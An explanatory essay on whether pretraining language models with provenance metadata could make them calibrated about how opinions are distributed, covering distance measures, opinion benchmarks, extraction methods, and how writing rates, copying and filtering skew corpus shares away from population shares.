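# Can provenance metadata in pretraining make language models calibrated about how opinions are distributed?

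## What it means for a model to be calibrated about opinions

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of documents, called its training corpus. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people ask the chatbots about contested topics such as abortion and immigration. On such questions, the share of a model's answers that express each view often differs from the share of survey respondents who hold it. This may be partly because developers usually strip each document of its provenance metadata, which is information about where the document comes from, such as its web address, country, date or author's viewpoint. A model trained with this information might learn who holds which opinion, and so how common each opinion is.

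### One survey question

Suppose a survey asks a city's residents whether the city should expand its car-free streets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses this question with the hypothetical shares for residents in the first row below. The other rows are also hypothetical.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
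| Residents | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Training corpus | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model A's answers | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Model B's answers | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The residents are the target population, the people whose views the model is meant to represent. The first row is their opinion distribution. The second row gives corpus shares, which are the proportions of training text on each side of the question, counting only text that takes a side. Opinion calibration is agreement between a model's row and the residents' row.

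Both models are miscalibrated, in opposite directions. Model A gives far too much weight to the most common view and too little to the others, which is flattening. Model B gives the three views about equal weight when they aren't equally common, which is over-balancing. A model could also be miscalibrated without flattening or over-balancing. If it answered 20%, 30%, 50%, its answers would be exactly as varied as the residents', but the wrong view would be the most common.

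The corpus row matters because people who want a compromise may write less than people who are angry. A model could then learn its corpus perfectly and still be wrong about the residents' opinions.

Two opinions can be equally common among the public while the documents about them in a real training corpus lean in opposite directions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the US public, training text and model answers on 32 questions that the Supreme Court had decided. In a 2010 survey, 78.8% of respondents agreed with the Court that lethal injection is constitutional. Documents on the subject in Dolma, an open training corpus, leaned against the ruling, averaging 2.25 on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive). In 2020, the same share of the public agreed with the ruling that employers may not fire people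 for being transgender, but the Dolma average was 4.87.

The models' answers mostly followed the training text rather than public opinion. Across the 32 questions, the answers of OLMo-Instruct, which was trained on Dolma, correlated at 0.63 with Dolma's leanings, while six of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the public overall. These numbers aren't enough to fill in a table like the one above, because an average stance doesn't give the share holding each view, and a correlation only shows that two things rise and fall together.

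### Where a model's shares come from

Pretraining is the first of two broad stages of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and adjusts the model to reduce the penalty.

Suppose that after the same opening words, 60% of documents support car-free streets and 40% oppose them. A model that assigns support a probability of *q* has an average loss of −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. A model that assigns support a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.98. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the shares in its corpus, whatever they are. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues,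 2024) makes the same argument, with the caveat that repeated passes over the same documents, or hints in the wording of a text, can complicate it. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions. Developers first train it on example requests with good responses. Then they commonly collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that the reward is given to single answers, never to a distribution of answers. A model therefore scores highest by always giving the best-scoring answer, although developers usually preserve some variety by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained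 model.

This could plausibly cause flattening. If raters slightly prefer answers in favour of broad expansion, the reward gives the model no incentive to keep expressing the views of the other half of the residents. Elle (2025) warns in *Reward Model Perspectives* that training towards one "average" user risks this loss of diversity. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained models were further from human survey answers than their base models in almost every comparison.

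Provenance metadata would enter at the first stage. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, pretrained models on news articles with the web address, country and continent written in front of each one. An invented article in that format looks like this:

```
URL        (web address of a Utrecht newspaper)
COUNTRY    Netherlands
CONTINENT  Europe
TITLE      Shopkeepers split over car-free centre
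CONTENT    The council votes on Thursday on a plan to ...
```

Without tags, the same article is just:

```
TITLE      Shopkeepers split over car-free centre
CONTENT    The council votes on Thursday on a plan to ...
```

Each of the first three lines is a tag, and pretraining a model to predict a document's text given its tags is metadata conditioning. The reason to expect anything from it is fairly simple. The overall share of a view is a weighted average of its shares within separate groups:

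P(view) = Σ *w*(group) × P(view | group)

Each group's weight *w* is its share of the people in a population, but in a corpus it depends on how much the group publishes. A model trained without tags mostly learns from the groups' text mixed together, though wording and subject matter give some clues to the source. A model trained with tags may have a better chance of learning each group's distribution separately. If it does, someone could recombine the distributions using the population's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues tested factual questions whose answers differ by country, such as which agency releases census numbers, rather than opinions. A newspaper's country is also only a rough guide to what the people living there think.

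### The usual sense of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" normally means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct.

A model can have either kind of calibration without the other, as *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed. The paper used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had picked these pairs because people disagreed about them. Baan and colleagues imagined a perfect predictor that outputs, for every pair, the share of people who gave each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so the usual scoring counts it as right 100% of the time. But its average confidence is about 75%, because people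 disagree, so the standard measure gives it a calibration error of 0.25.

The reverse happened with a real model, RoBERTa. Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities with a single adjustment, reduced its usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, which is very good. Its distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, so about 22 percentage points were still misplaced on a typical pair.

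Wagner and Abend object to treating annotators' shares as calibration, since the proportion of people who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. This seems right wherever there is a fact to be correct about. The objection has much less force for opinions on car-free streets, where the goal is to get the shares themselves right and nobody needs to read them as the probability of being correct. The question "What share of residents want to keep current access?" also has a correct answer, 20%, and a model's confidence in that answer can be well or badly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

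### Whose opinions, where and when

The prevalence of a view is defined only for a particular population, place and date. In the Supreme Court survey that Xu and colleagues used, 53.6% of respondents agreed that states cannot ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Agreement was 77.4% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats. A model that estimated 54% would be nearly exact for the country as a whole, but about 23 points too low for Republicans and 25 points too high for Democrats.

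A model can match the overall distribution of opinions while reversing the answers of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps these percentages is wrong by 60 points for each group, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. This is a mathematical possibility that they did not observe in a model, but it means that a claim of opinion calibration applies only to the level, such as the whole population or a group, at which someone checked it.

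Mismatched dates cause a similar problem. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models with a 2019 opinion survey, but the models' training text ran into 2024 and 2025. If opinions changed in between, some of the models' apparent errors may be accurate for a later year. Grief-Albert and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models reflect a particular period or a blend of several.

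Even with all three named, the target is only an estimate. The Supreme Court survey had between 1,500 and 2,158 respondents per question, and even a perfectly random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. It is also not obvious which population to use for a general chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question about ChatGPT and leave it open.

### Three aims for a model facing disagreement

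Matching a population is only one aim a developer might have. Pluralistic alignment, the field that studies how AI systems should handle differing human values, mostly follows Sorensen and colleagues in distinguishing three aims.

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, the model would lay out all three positions, which it could do well without knowing how many residents hold each. Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason consistently from that priority. Opinion calibration corresponds to the third kind, distributional pluralism. The model should be as likely to give each answer as a random member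 of the reference population, so if asked many times, it would favour broad expansion half the time.

The aims can conflict, since a single answer that covers everything is not a random draw from the residents. Overton pluralism may still need opinion calibration, because a list that gives equal space to a view held by 2% of people and one held by 90% creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which a model can do properly only if it estimates the shares roughly correctly.

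### When a model should match the shares

On settled factual questions, a model shouldn't give each answer as often as people believe it. Wagner and Abend use the example of a 2022 survey that asked American adults whether the Earth is flat or round. Roughly 80% said round, 10% said flat and 10% were unsure. A model that sampled its answers in these proportions would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. The 10% figure is the right answer only to the question of how many Americans believe the Earth is flat.

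Distinguishing settled questions from contested ones takes some judgment. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. A popular falsehood might count as reasonable by that last test, which is presumably one reason they allow developers to add top-down restrictions. Current models may not be especially prone to treating popular falsehoods as reasonable. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models back away from scientific consensus when users express doubt. It found that they don't adopt false balance, but warns that some hold firm for reasons that could fail later.

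People disagree about whether a model should match the distribution of opinions on contested questions. The case for matching is strongest when somebody wants to learn about a population. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of public health messages about vaccination. The medical evidence may be clear, but attitudes vary with religious belief and trust in institutions, and a health department that hears only the most typical attitude will write for the wrong audience. Researchers who test survey questions on simulated respondents also need the whole distribution.

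*IssueBench* (2025) tested eight leading models from late 2024 on writing requests about political issues. Every model took a consistent stance on at least 70% of the issues without being told to take one, and nearly all of those issues lacked a consensus in society. If the alternative is giving every user the same opinion, matching the distribution of opinions looks better than it does compared with an imagined neutral model.

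Wagner and Abend object that sampling hides the plurality it is supposed to represent. Each user sees one answer, so a resident who draws "keep current access" learns nothing about the 80% who disagree. They think this problem remains even when every opinion is legitimate. Sorensen and colleagues add that a proportional model expresses a harmful view more often when that view is more popular. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that structural inequalities help shape the distribution of opinion, so a model that copies the distribution may repeat existing exclusions while seeming neutral.

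None of these objections is an argument for equal shares. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training datasets they studied, but they decline to recommend an even balance. They note that giving every opinion equal room could mean making room for defenses of Nazism. They ask developers to document what is in the data.

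A model can either voice an opinion drawn from a distribution or report the distribution, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. The objection to sampling applies only to voicing an opinion. An answer like "about half of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change" leaves nobody out and endorses nothing, and it is close to what Wagner and Abend recommend. Reporting also takes just as much opinion calibration as sampling does. So there is a good case for wanting models to get the shares right, and a much weaker one for having them sample opinions in ordinary conversation. The worry about inequality applies to both, because a reported share still depends on whom the surveyors counted and who felt free to answer them.

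## How a model's opinion distribution is measured

To measure opinion calibration, researchers take a survey question, get a distribution of answers from the model, and calculate how far that distribution is from the distribution of people's answers. Each step can be done in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models looks better calibrated.

### The distance between two distributions

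Suppose a question has four possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and people's answers split 40/30/20/10. A flattened model gives 90/10/0/0, while an over-balanced model gives 25/25/25/25, which is what someone would guess if they knew nothing about the question or the people.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

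TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are *i*. For the flattened model, the distance is ½ (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.50, so half of its answers would have to change to match the distribution of people's answers. For the over-balanced model, it is ½ (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20.

Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far along the scale the misplaced answers are. It is the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving every answer by one step counts as 1. The calculation uses running totals, which are the shares added up from the start of the scale:

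W = Σₖ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|

People's running totals after the first three answers are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. (The fourth total is always 1.) The flattened model's totals are 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00, so its distance is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.90. The over-balanced model's totals are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so its distance is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50.

| | Shares | Right modal answer? | Total variation | Wasserstein |
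|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40/30/20/10 | – | – | – |
| Flattened model | 90/10/0/0 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Over-balanced model (uniform guess) | 25/25/25/25 | No, a four-way tie | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The uniform guess scores better than the flattened model on both distances, even though only the flattened model gets the modal answer (the most common one) right. A model that predicted shares of 24/26/25/25 would get the modal answer wrong and still score better than the flattened model, with a total variation distance of 0.20 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.51. The flattened model's larger distances are correct, because it misstates the shares badly. But a fairly small distance doesn't show that a model has learned which view is most common.

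The choice between total variation and Wasserstein distance depends mostly on whether the answers have an order. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, imagine a question to which everyone answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation gives both models the worst possible score of 1, while Wasserstein distance penalises "not at all" more heavily. However, the usual Wasserstein calculation assumes that answers are evenly spaced, so the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts the same as the step from "agree" to "disagree". Wasserstein distance is unsuitable if the answers are a list of political parties, because steps along the list are meaningless.

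Many papers use a third measure, Jensen–Shannon distance, which also ignores order. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m* = ½(*p* + *q*):

JS = √(½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ))

In the example, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.51 for the flattened model and 0.20 for the uniform guess, so the uniform guess again scores better. Elle uses Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered answers and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones, which seems sensible.

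Papers also report Wasserstein distances on different scales. With four answers, the raw distance can be as large as 3, and some papers divide by this maximum, which turns the 0.90 and 0.50 above into 0.30 and 0.17.

### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a rule for scoring. Four of them come up often in work on opinion distributions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Whose opinions | Source of the true shares | Score |
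|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 | US adults and 60 groups | Polls, with survey weights | 1 − Wasserstein (0–1 scale) |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 | People in each surveyed country | Counts of respondents | 1 − Jensen–Shannon |
| WorldValuesBench | 239, of which 36 in the published test | Groups by continent, urban or rural area, and education | Five random respondents per group | Wasserstein (0–1 scale) |
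| VITAL | 1,857 with shares | Mainly people in each surveyed country | Existing datasets | Jensen–Shannon |

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls on subjects from guns to personal relationships, run between 2017 and 2021 by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Because Pew records each respondent's characteristics, OpinionQA has separate answer shares for groups such as Democrats or people over 65. They describe it as a probe for understanding models and warn developers against indiscriminately optimising for it, since exactly matching the US population may not be desirable.

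GlobalOpinionQA extends the idea to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and tested an Anthropic model on them. When they asked the model how someone from Russia would answer whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable". Among the Russian respondents, "morally acceptable" was the more common answer, chosen by 42.1%, while about 31% chose "morally unacceptable".

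*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) is a finer test of groups within the World Values Survey. It turns the survey into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a respondent's characteristics and a question with the respondent's answer. The paper's own test uses 36 questions and 46 groups, such as university-educated people in rural Africa. It reports the percentage of questions on which a model comes within a chosen distance of people's answers.

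For *VITAL*, a health benchmark, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas for questions about health that were open to several opinions. Human annotators checked a tenth of the benchmark and judged only about 83% of the questions with shares to be health-related. One dilemma is whether a parent should leave an overweight 12-year-old alone or enforce a diet. Shetty and colleagues use country data to construct the true shares for the poll questions, so these questions bear most directly on how common an opinion is.

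Two papers can use the same benchmark name for different sets of questions. For example, Wu and colleagues use a processed version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions, and describe VITAL as its subset on healthcare and the environment. Their scores therefore aren't directly comparable with scores on the original versions.

The benchmarks also differ in how they treat people who don't take a position. OpinionQA leaves refusals out of the distance calculation and WorldValuesBench treats "don't know" as missing, whereas GlobalOpinionQA includes "don't know" among the answers on some questions. If 40% support a policy, 40% oppose it and 20% don't know, dropping the last group raises measured support from 40% to 50%. The benchmark then compares the model only with people who have an opinion.

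### How accurate the true shares are

OpinionQA is the only one of the four that clearly uses survey weights, which correct for some groups being more likely than others to be in a survey. Durmus and colleagues divide the number of a country's respondents who chose an answer by the number who answered the question, without weights. VITAL's poll questions come from existing datasets, including GlobalOpinionQA, so their shares are presumably unweighted wherever the original shares were.

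WorldValuesBench departs furthest from real populations. Zhao and colleagues drew five respondents at random from each group, whatever its size, so rural graduates in Oceania count as much as urban graduates in Asia when the groups are pooled. The pooled distribution is useful for testing whether models respond to group characteristics, but it doesn't show how opinions are distributed in the world.

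Sampling error varies just as much. If *n* people answer a question and half choose one answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). The OpinionQA polls had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, so their national margins are about 2 and 1 percentage points, respectively. Weighting the responses usually widens these margins somewhat. A group with only 100 respondents has a margin of about 10 points. The World Values Survey requires at least 1,200 respondents per country, which gives a margin of just under 3 points. Most of GlobalOpinionQA comes from Pew's surveys, whose margins depend on how many people Pew interviewed in each country.

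The WorldValuesBench test has only 230 human answers per question, so the pooled shares have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also drew one model answer for each human answer, which adds sampling error from the model. If the true split were 40/30/20/10, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still be about 0.03 away by chance on their 0-to-1 Wasserstein scale. That doesn't matter much for checking whether a model is within 0.2, but it does for comparing two good models.

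### Getting a distribution out of a model

A survey respondent gives one answer, but researchers need a whole distribution from the model. The methods they use can give quite different distributions for the same model and question.

The method that takes the least compute is to label the answers with letters and read the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if a model answering a three-option question gives A 24%, B 12%, C 4% and all other tokens 60%, its opinion distribution becomes 60/30/10. The models they tested put at least 30% of their probability on the answer letters on average, so other tokens could still get most of it.

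The best-known fault of letter probabilities is position bias, a tendency to favour a letter or a place in the list regardless of the answer there. A model that always gives 40/30/20/10 to A, B, C and D would score perfectly on the example question. If the researchers reversed the order of the answers, its total variation distance would be 0.40 and its Wasserstein distance 1.00, although its "opinions" had not changed.

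Santurkar and colleagues checked for order effects by shuffling the answers. Every model's score dropped a little, but the ranking of the models and the groups they matched best stayed largely the same. They suspect the scores dropped partly because people are also sensitive to order, and the human respondents had seen the answers in the usual order. Durmus and colleagues ran a similar check, and their main conclusions also held. These checks are good evidence for comparisons between models or countries, but weaker evidence that any single distance is accurate, since a bias that affects every model equally would not change the rankings. Grief-Albert and colleagues found signs of position bias in a 14-billion-parameter model whose letter probabilities scored hardly better than a uniform guess, and they used a different method for their main results.

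Letter probabilities can also be too concentrated. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared three models with World Values Survey respondents using entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.766, and the models' letter probabilities had between 0.17 and 0.51. Some of the concentration can come from the researchers' own settings. Wu and colleagues, for example, estimate letter probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. Applied to a model that gives 40/30/20/10, that temperature would produce roughly 95/5/0/0, so a calibrated model would look flattened. (Their method averages over many simulated perspectives, which can restore some of the spread.)

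Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues set up an imaginary interview and sampled 100 free-text answers to each question without showing the model any options. A second language model then matched each answer to an option. Because the first model sees no list, the order of the options can't bias its answers, and researchers can read what it wrote.

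Free answers, however, have to be classified by a judging model, which agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of 200 answers, or 81% when both thought the answer fitted one of the options. On average, between 79% and 87% of the base models' answers were usable. If the judge discards 20 of 100 answers, and most of those are vague answers from the middle of the scale, the remaining 80 will make the model look more polarised than it is. Sampling also adds noise. If a model's probabilities were exactly 40/30/20/10, the distribution estimated from 100 usable answers would differ from them by an average total variation distance of about 0.07. The method also takes a lot of sampling, since 59 questions for seven populations require 41,300 answers per model.

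Researchers can ask the model for a sequence of simulated answers from different respondents in one response, such as "A, C, A, B, A", instead of sampling each answer separately. This needs only one response and no access to probabilities. But the model generates each answer based partly on the earlier ones, so they aren't independent draws, and a run of As could make another A more or less likely. The measurement is also coarse, because with 20 answers each option's share can only be a multiple of 5%.

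The simplest method is to ask the model for percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses it because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that stated percentages match human opinion better than letter probabilities or a sequence of answers. The method also works with commercial models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

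When models state percentages, they tend to spread them too evenly across the answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, the stated percentages had an entropy between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.766 for people. Stated percentages can also disagree with the same model's choice when it has to pick one answer. When Liu and colleagues asked models to answer as a member of a particular country, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one whose letter was most probable on 37% of questions, averaged over three models.

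Liu and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on stated percentages alone, since a model can score well on a stated distribution whose top answer it would never give. That is true if the developer always takes the most probable token, but many chatbots sample their answers. The researchers propose mixing the stated percentages with the model's token probabilities. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture's top answer matched the most probable letter 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages, but the total variation distance from people's answers rose from 28.8 to 33.8 points. The mixture is a reasonable summary score, but users would not see it, because the model neither states it nor samples from it.

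Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish emulation, which means counting the opinions a model gives in individual answers, from estimation, which means asking the model to state the share of each opinion. Keeping the two separate makes more sense than combining them. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, and base and post-trained models tend to differ in which they do better.

### Why every comparison needs a uniform guess

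Modal accuracy and distance also disagree for real models, as they did in the worked example. In *Speak vs. Know*, stated percentages scored between 0.843 and 0.875 on the OpinionQA scale, where 1 is a perfect match, and letter probabilities scored between 0.765 and 0.804. When Liu and colleagues scored only the top answer, with partial credit for answers close to the right one on the answer scale, the gap almost disappeared. Stated percentages scored 0.765 to 0.809 and letter probabilities 0.748 to 0.813. The stated percentages had done better mainly because they were more spread out, which is also true of a uniform guess.

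A similar effect can make a model seem to understand a country. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia surprisingly well, and suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals from regional media. In their 2026 paper, Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for another model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, whose training data contained almost no Mongolian text. This time they gave a simpler explanation. Mongolian respondents' answers are nearly uniform, so any model that spreads its answers evenly will match them. They don't rule out real agreement, but real agreement and an even spread would both produce a high score.

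Zhao and colleagues compared the models with a uniform guess. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 of people's answers on 75% of questions, Mixtral-8x7B on 72.2%, Vicuna-7B on 25% and Alpaca-7B on 11.1%. Vicuna and Alpaca did worse than the uniform guess, which ignores both the question and the group. These are old models, but the comparison is still useful. The 0.2 threshold is also lenient, since the uniform guess in the worked example is 0.17 away on the same scale. Zhao and colleagues also tested a majority baseline, which always gives a group's most common answer. In the worked example, it would answer 100/0/0/0, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.00 before rescaling. That is worse than the flattened model, even though the baseline always has the right modal answer.

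Researchers have to score the uniform guess separately for each population. On the economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, its total variation distance was 0.235 for very conservative Americans and 0.343 for very liberal ones, whose answers were less evenly spread. A model with a distance of 0.28 for both groups would be worse than the uniform guess for the very conservative group and better for the very liberal one, even though its two scores are the same.

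The choice of questions matters for the same reason. VITAL keeps questions on which several opinions are plausible, which probably favours models that spread their answers evenly. A uniform guess scores badly on questions where people mostly agree. If people's answers split 90/10/0/0, a uniform guess would have a total variation distance of 0.65 and a Wasserstein distance of 1.40, while the model that looked flattened in the worked example would match their answers exactly.

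## How the share of a view changes between population, corpus and model

Before a model can express an opinion, people have to write it down, their text has to enter the training corpus, and the model has to learn from it. A view's share can change between population and corpus, and again between corpus and model.

### Who writes the text

A view's corpus share depends on how many people hold it and how many documents each of them contributes on average:

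corpus share of view *v* = *p*ᵥ*d*ᵥ / Σ *p*ᵤ*d*ᵤ

Here *p*ᵥ is the share of the population that holds the view, and *d*ᵥ is the average number of documents per holder that end up in the corpus. *d*ᵥ depends on how many holders write, how much each writer produces, how often others copy the text, and how much of it survives filtering. The table shows one hypothetical way that a 50/30/20 split of opinion among 1,000 residents about car-free streets could produce the corpus shares of 60/10/30 used earlier.

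| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) |
| Residents who write about it | 20 (53%) | 6 (16%) | 12 (32%) |
| Documents they write | 60 (40%) | 30 (20%) | 60 (40%) |
| Documents including copies | 120 (44%) | 30 (11%) | 120 (44%) |
| Documents left after filtering | 60 (60%) | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |

People who want exemptions rarely write, nobody copies what they write, and the filter removes two thirds of their documents. The share favoring broad expansion falls to 40% and then rises to 60%, so distortions at different stages can partly cancel out. The distribution of views in the final corpus is a total variation distance of 0.20 from the distribution among residents, and a model that learned the corpus distribution perfectly would be off by the same amount.

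Corpus shares are biased when how much people write is related to what they think. If *d*ᵥ is the same for every view, it cancels out of the formula, and the corpus shares match the population on average even if 1% of people write everything. Having so few writers only makes the corpus noisier, like a poll with few respondents.

Some people post far more online than others. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Facebook users react to false news, cites the "90-9-1 rule", a rule of thumb that 90% of users only read, 9% comment or edit, and 1% create the content. The study covers 294,988 people who had commented, so they were already more active than most users. Only 7.1% of them ever challenged a doubtful claim, and more than four fifths of those did so just once. An estimate of how common doubt was based on these challenges would miss every doubter who kept quiet.

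There is less evidence that how much people write is related to their opinions. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) found that the most active Twitter users in the independence debate clustered more tightly around three poles of opinion than other users did. If that holds elsewhere, positions between the poles will be rarer in the text than among the people. But some of the tighter clustering may come from less noise in the opinion estimates. The researchers had already removed low-activity users to reduce that noise, and stricter activity thresholds presumably reduce it further.

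Heavy posters aren't always the most political people. *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze* (2026) divided the users in one online conversation into three groups. The most prolific group made up 12% of the users and wrote 25% of the posts, about 2.7 times as many per person as the largest group. It was also the least political, with 37% of its posts on political subjects, compared with 67% for the group whose posts spread most widely. So researchers probably have to measure the direction of the bias for each platform.

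Much political text doesn't come from individuals expressing a personal opinion. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), news outlets produced 43.7% of the political posts on the pages studied. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles on car-free streets adds 200 documents to the web, but those documents don't represent the opinions of 200 residents. In the same study, over 80% of political content came from pages that were not explicitly political, so a developer who looked only at political sources would miss most of it.

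### Copying and filtering

Copying can give a few authors even more weight. In the Los Angeles conversation, 2.5% of users received 46% of all reposts. If a corpus stored each repost as a separate document, those users' posts would make up a much larger share of the corpus than of the original posts.

Developers usually remove duplicates from a corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how the creators of RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages, skipped quality filtering and used the computing power for stricter removal of duplicates instead. Whether this brings a corpus closer to public opinion depends on why the copies exist. If 500 websites republish one columnist, keeping a single copy is right, because the column represents one person's view. But if the copies are a letter that 500 residents each signed and posted, removing duplicates discards 499 people. Because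 the text is identical in both cases, developers would need information about the authors to tell them apart. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how much copying, or its removal, shifts opinion shares in a web corpus.

Quality filters are better studied. A typical filter is a small classifier that keeps documents resembling a reference collection, such as Wikipedia. In a test described in the review *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 was more likely to rate text as high-quality if it came from wealthier, urban and larger schools. The review also reports that the word blocklist used to build C4, another web corpus, was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalised groups. *AboutMe* (2024) compared filters on websites whose creators describe themselves. Filters with different reference collections favoured different topics, and therefore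 people in different social roles. The study also found that software for detecting English tended to miss English pages from Asia, even after accounting for length and topic.

These studies measure whose text survives filtering, but not which opinions that text expresses. Wealth and location are related to political opinion in many countries, so filters probably change opinion shares too. The size and direction of the change could vary by question.

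### How political text is distributed in training corpora

Ceron and colleagues measured corpora most directly. They drew random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from six datasets and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral category includes documents with no political content, which explains why it covers more than 90% of every dataset.

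| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
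| OLMo 3 preference pairs | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Sampling error is small. The 95% interval for Dolma 3's ratio, for example, is 1.73 to 1.82. Classification error matters more. The classifier misses left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

A ratio of 1.77 means that 64% of the documents with a political leaning lean left. We can't tell from this whether the corpus overrepresents left-wing opinions, because Ceron and colleagues don't compare it with any population. The ratio also combines subjects that the left and right write about at different rates. Left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones were more often about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. So a corpus could lean left overall because the left writes about more subjects, yet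 underrepresent left-wing views on taxation.

Comparing Dolma 3 with Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more filtered, gives a rough indication of what heavier curation does. Left- and right-leaning documents from well-known news outlets make up about 1.3% of Dolma 3 and only 0.12% of Dolmino 3, but the overall left-to-right ratio hardly changes. The datasets may also have different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. It does suggest that a corpus can lose most of one kind of source and keep almost the same political balance.

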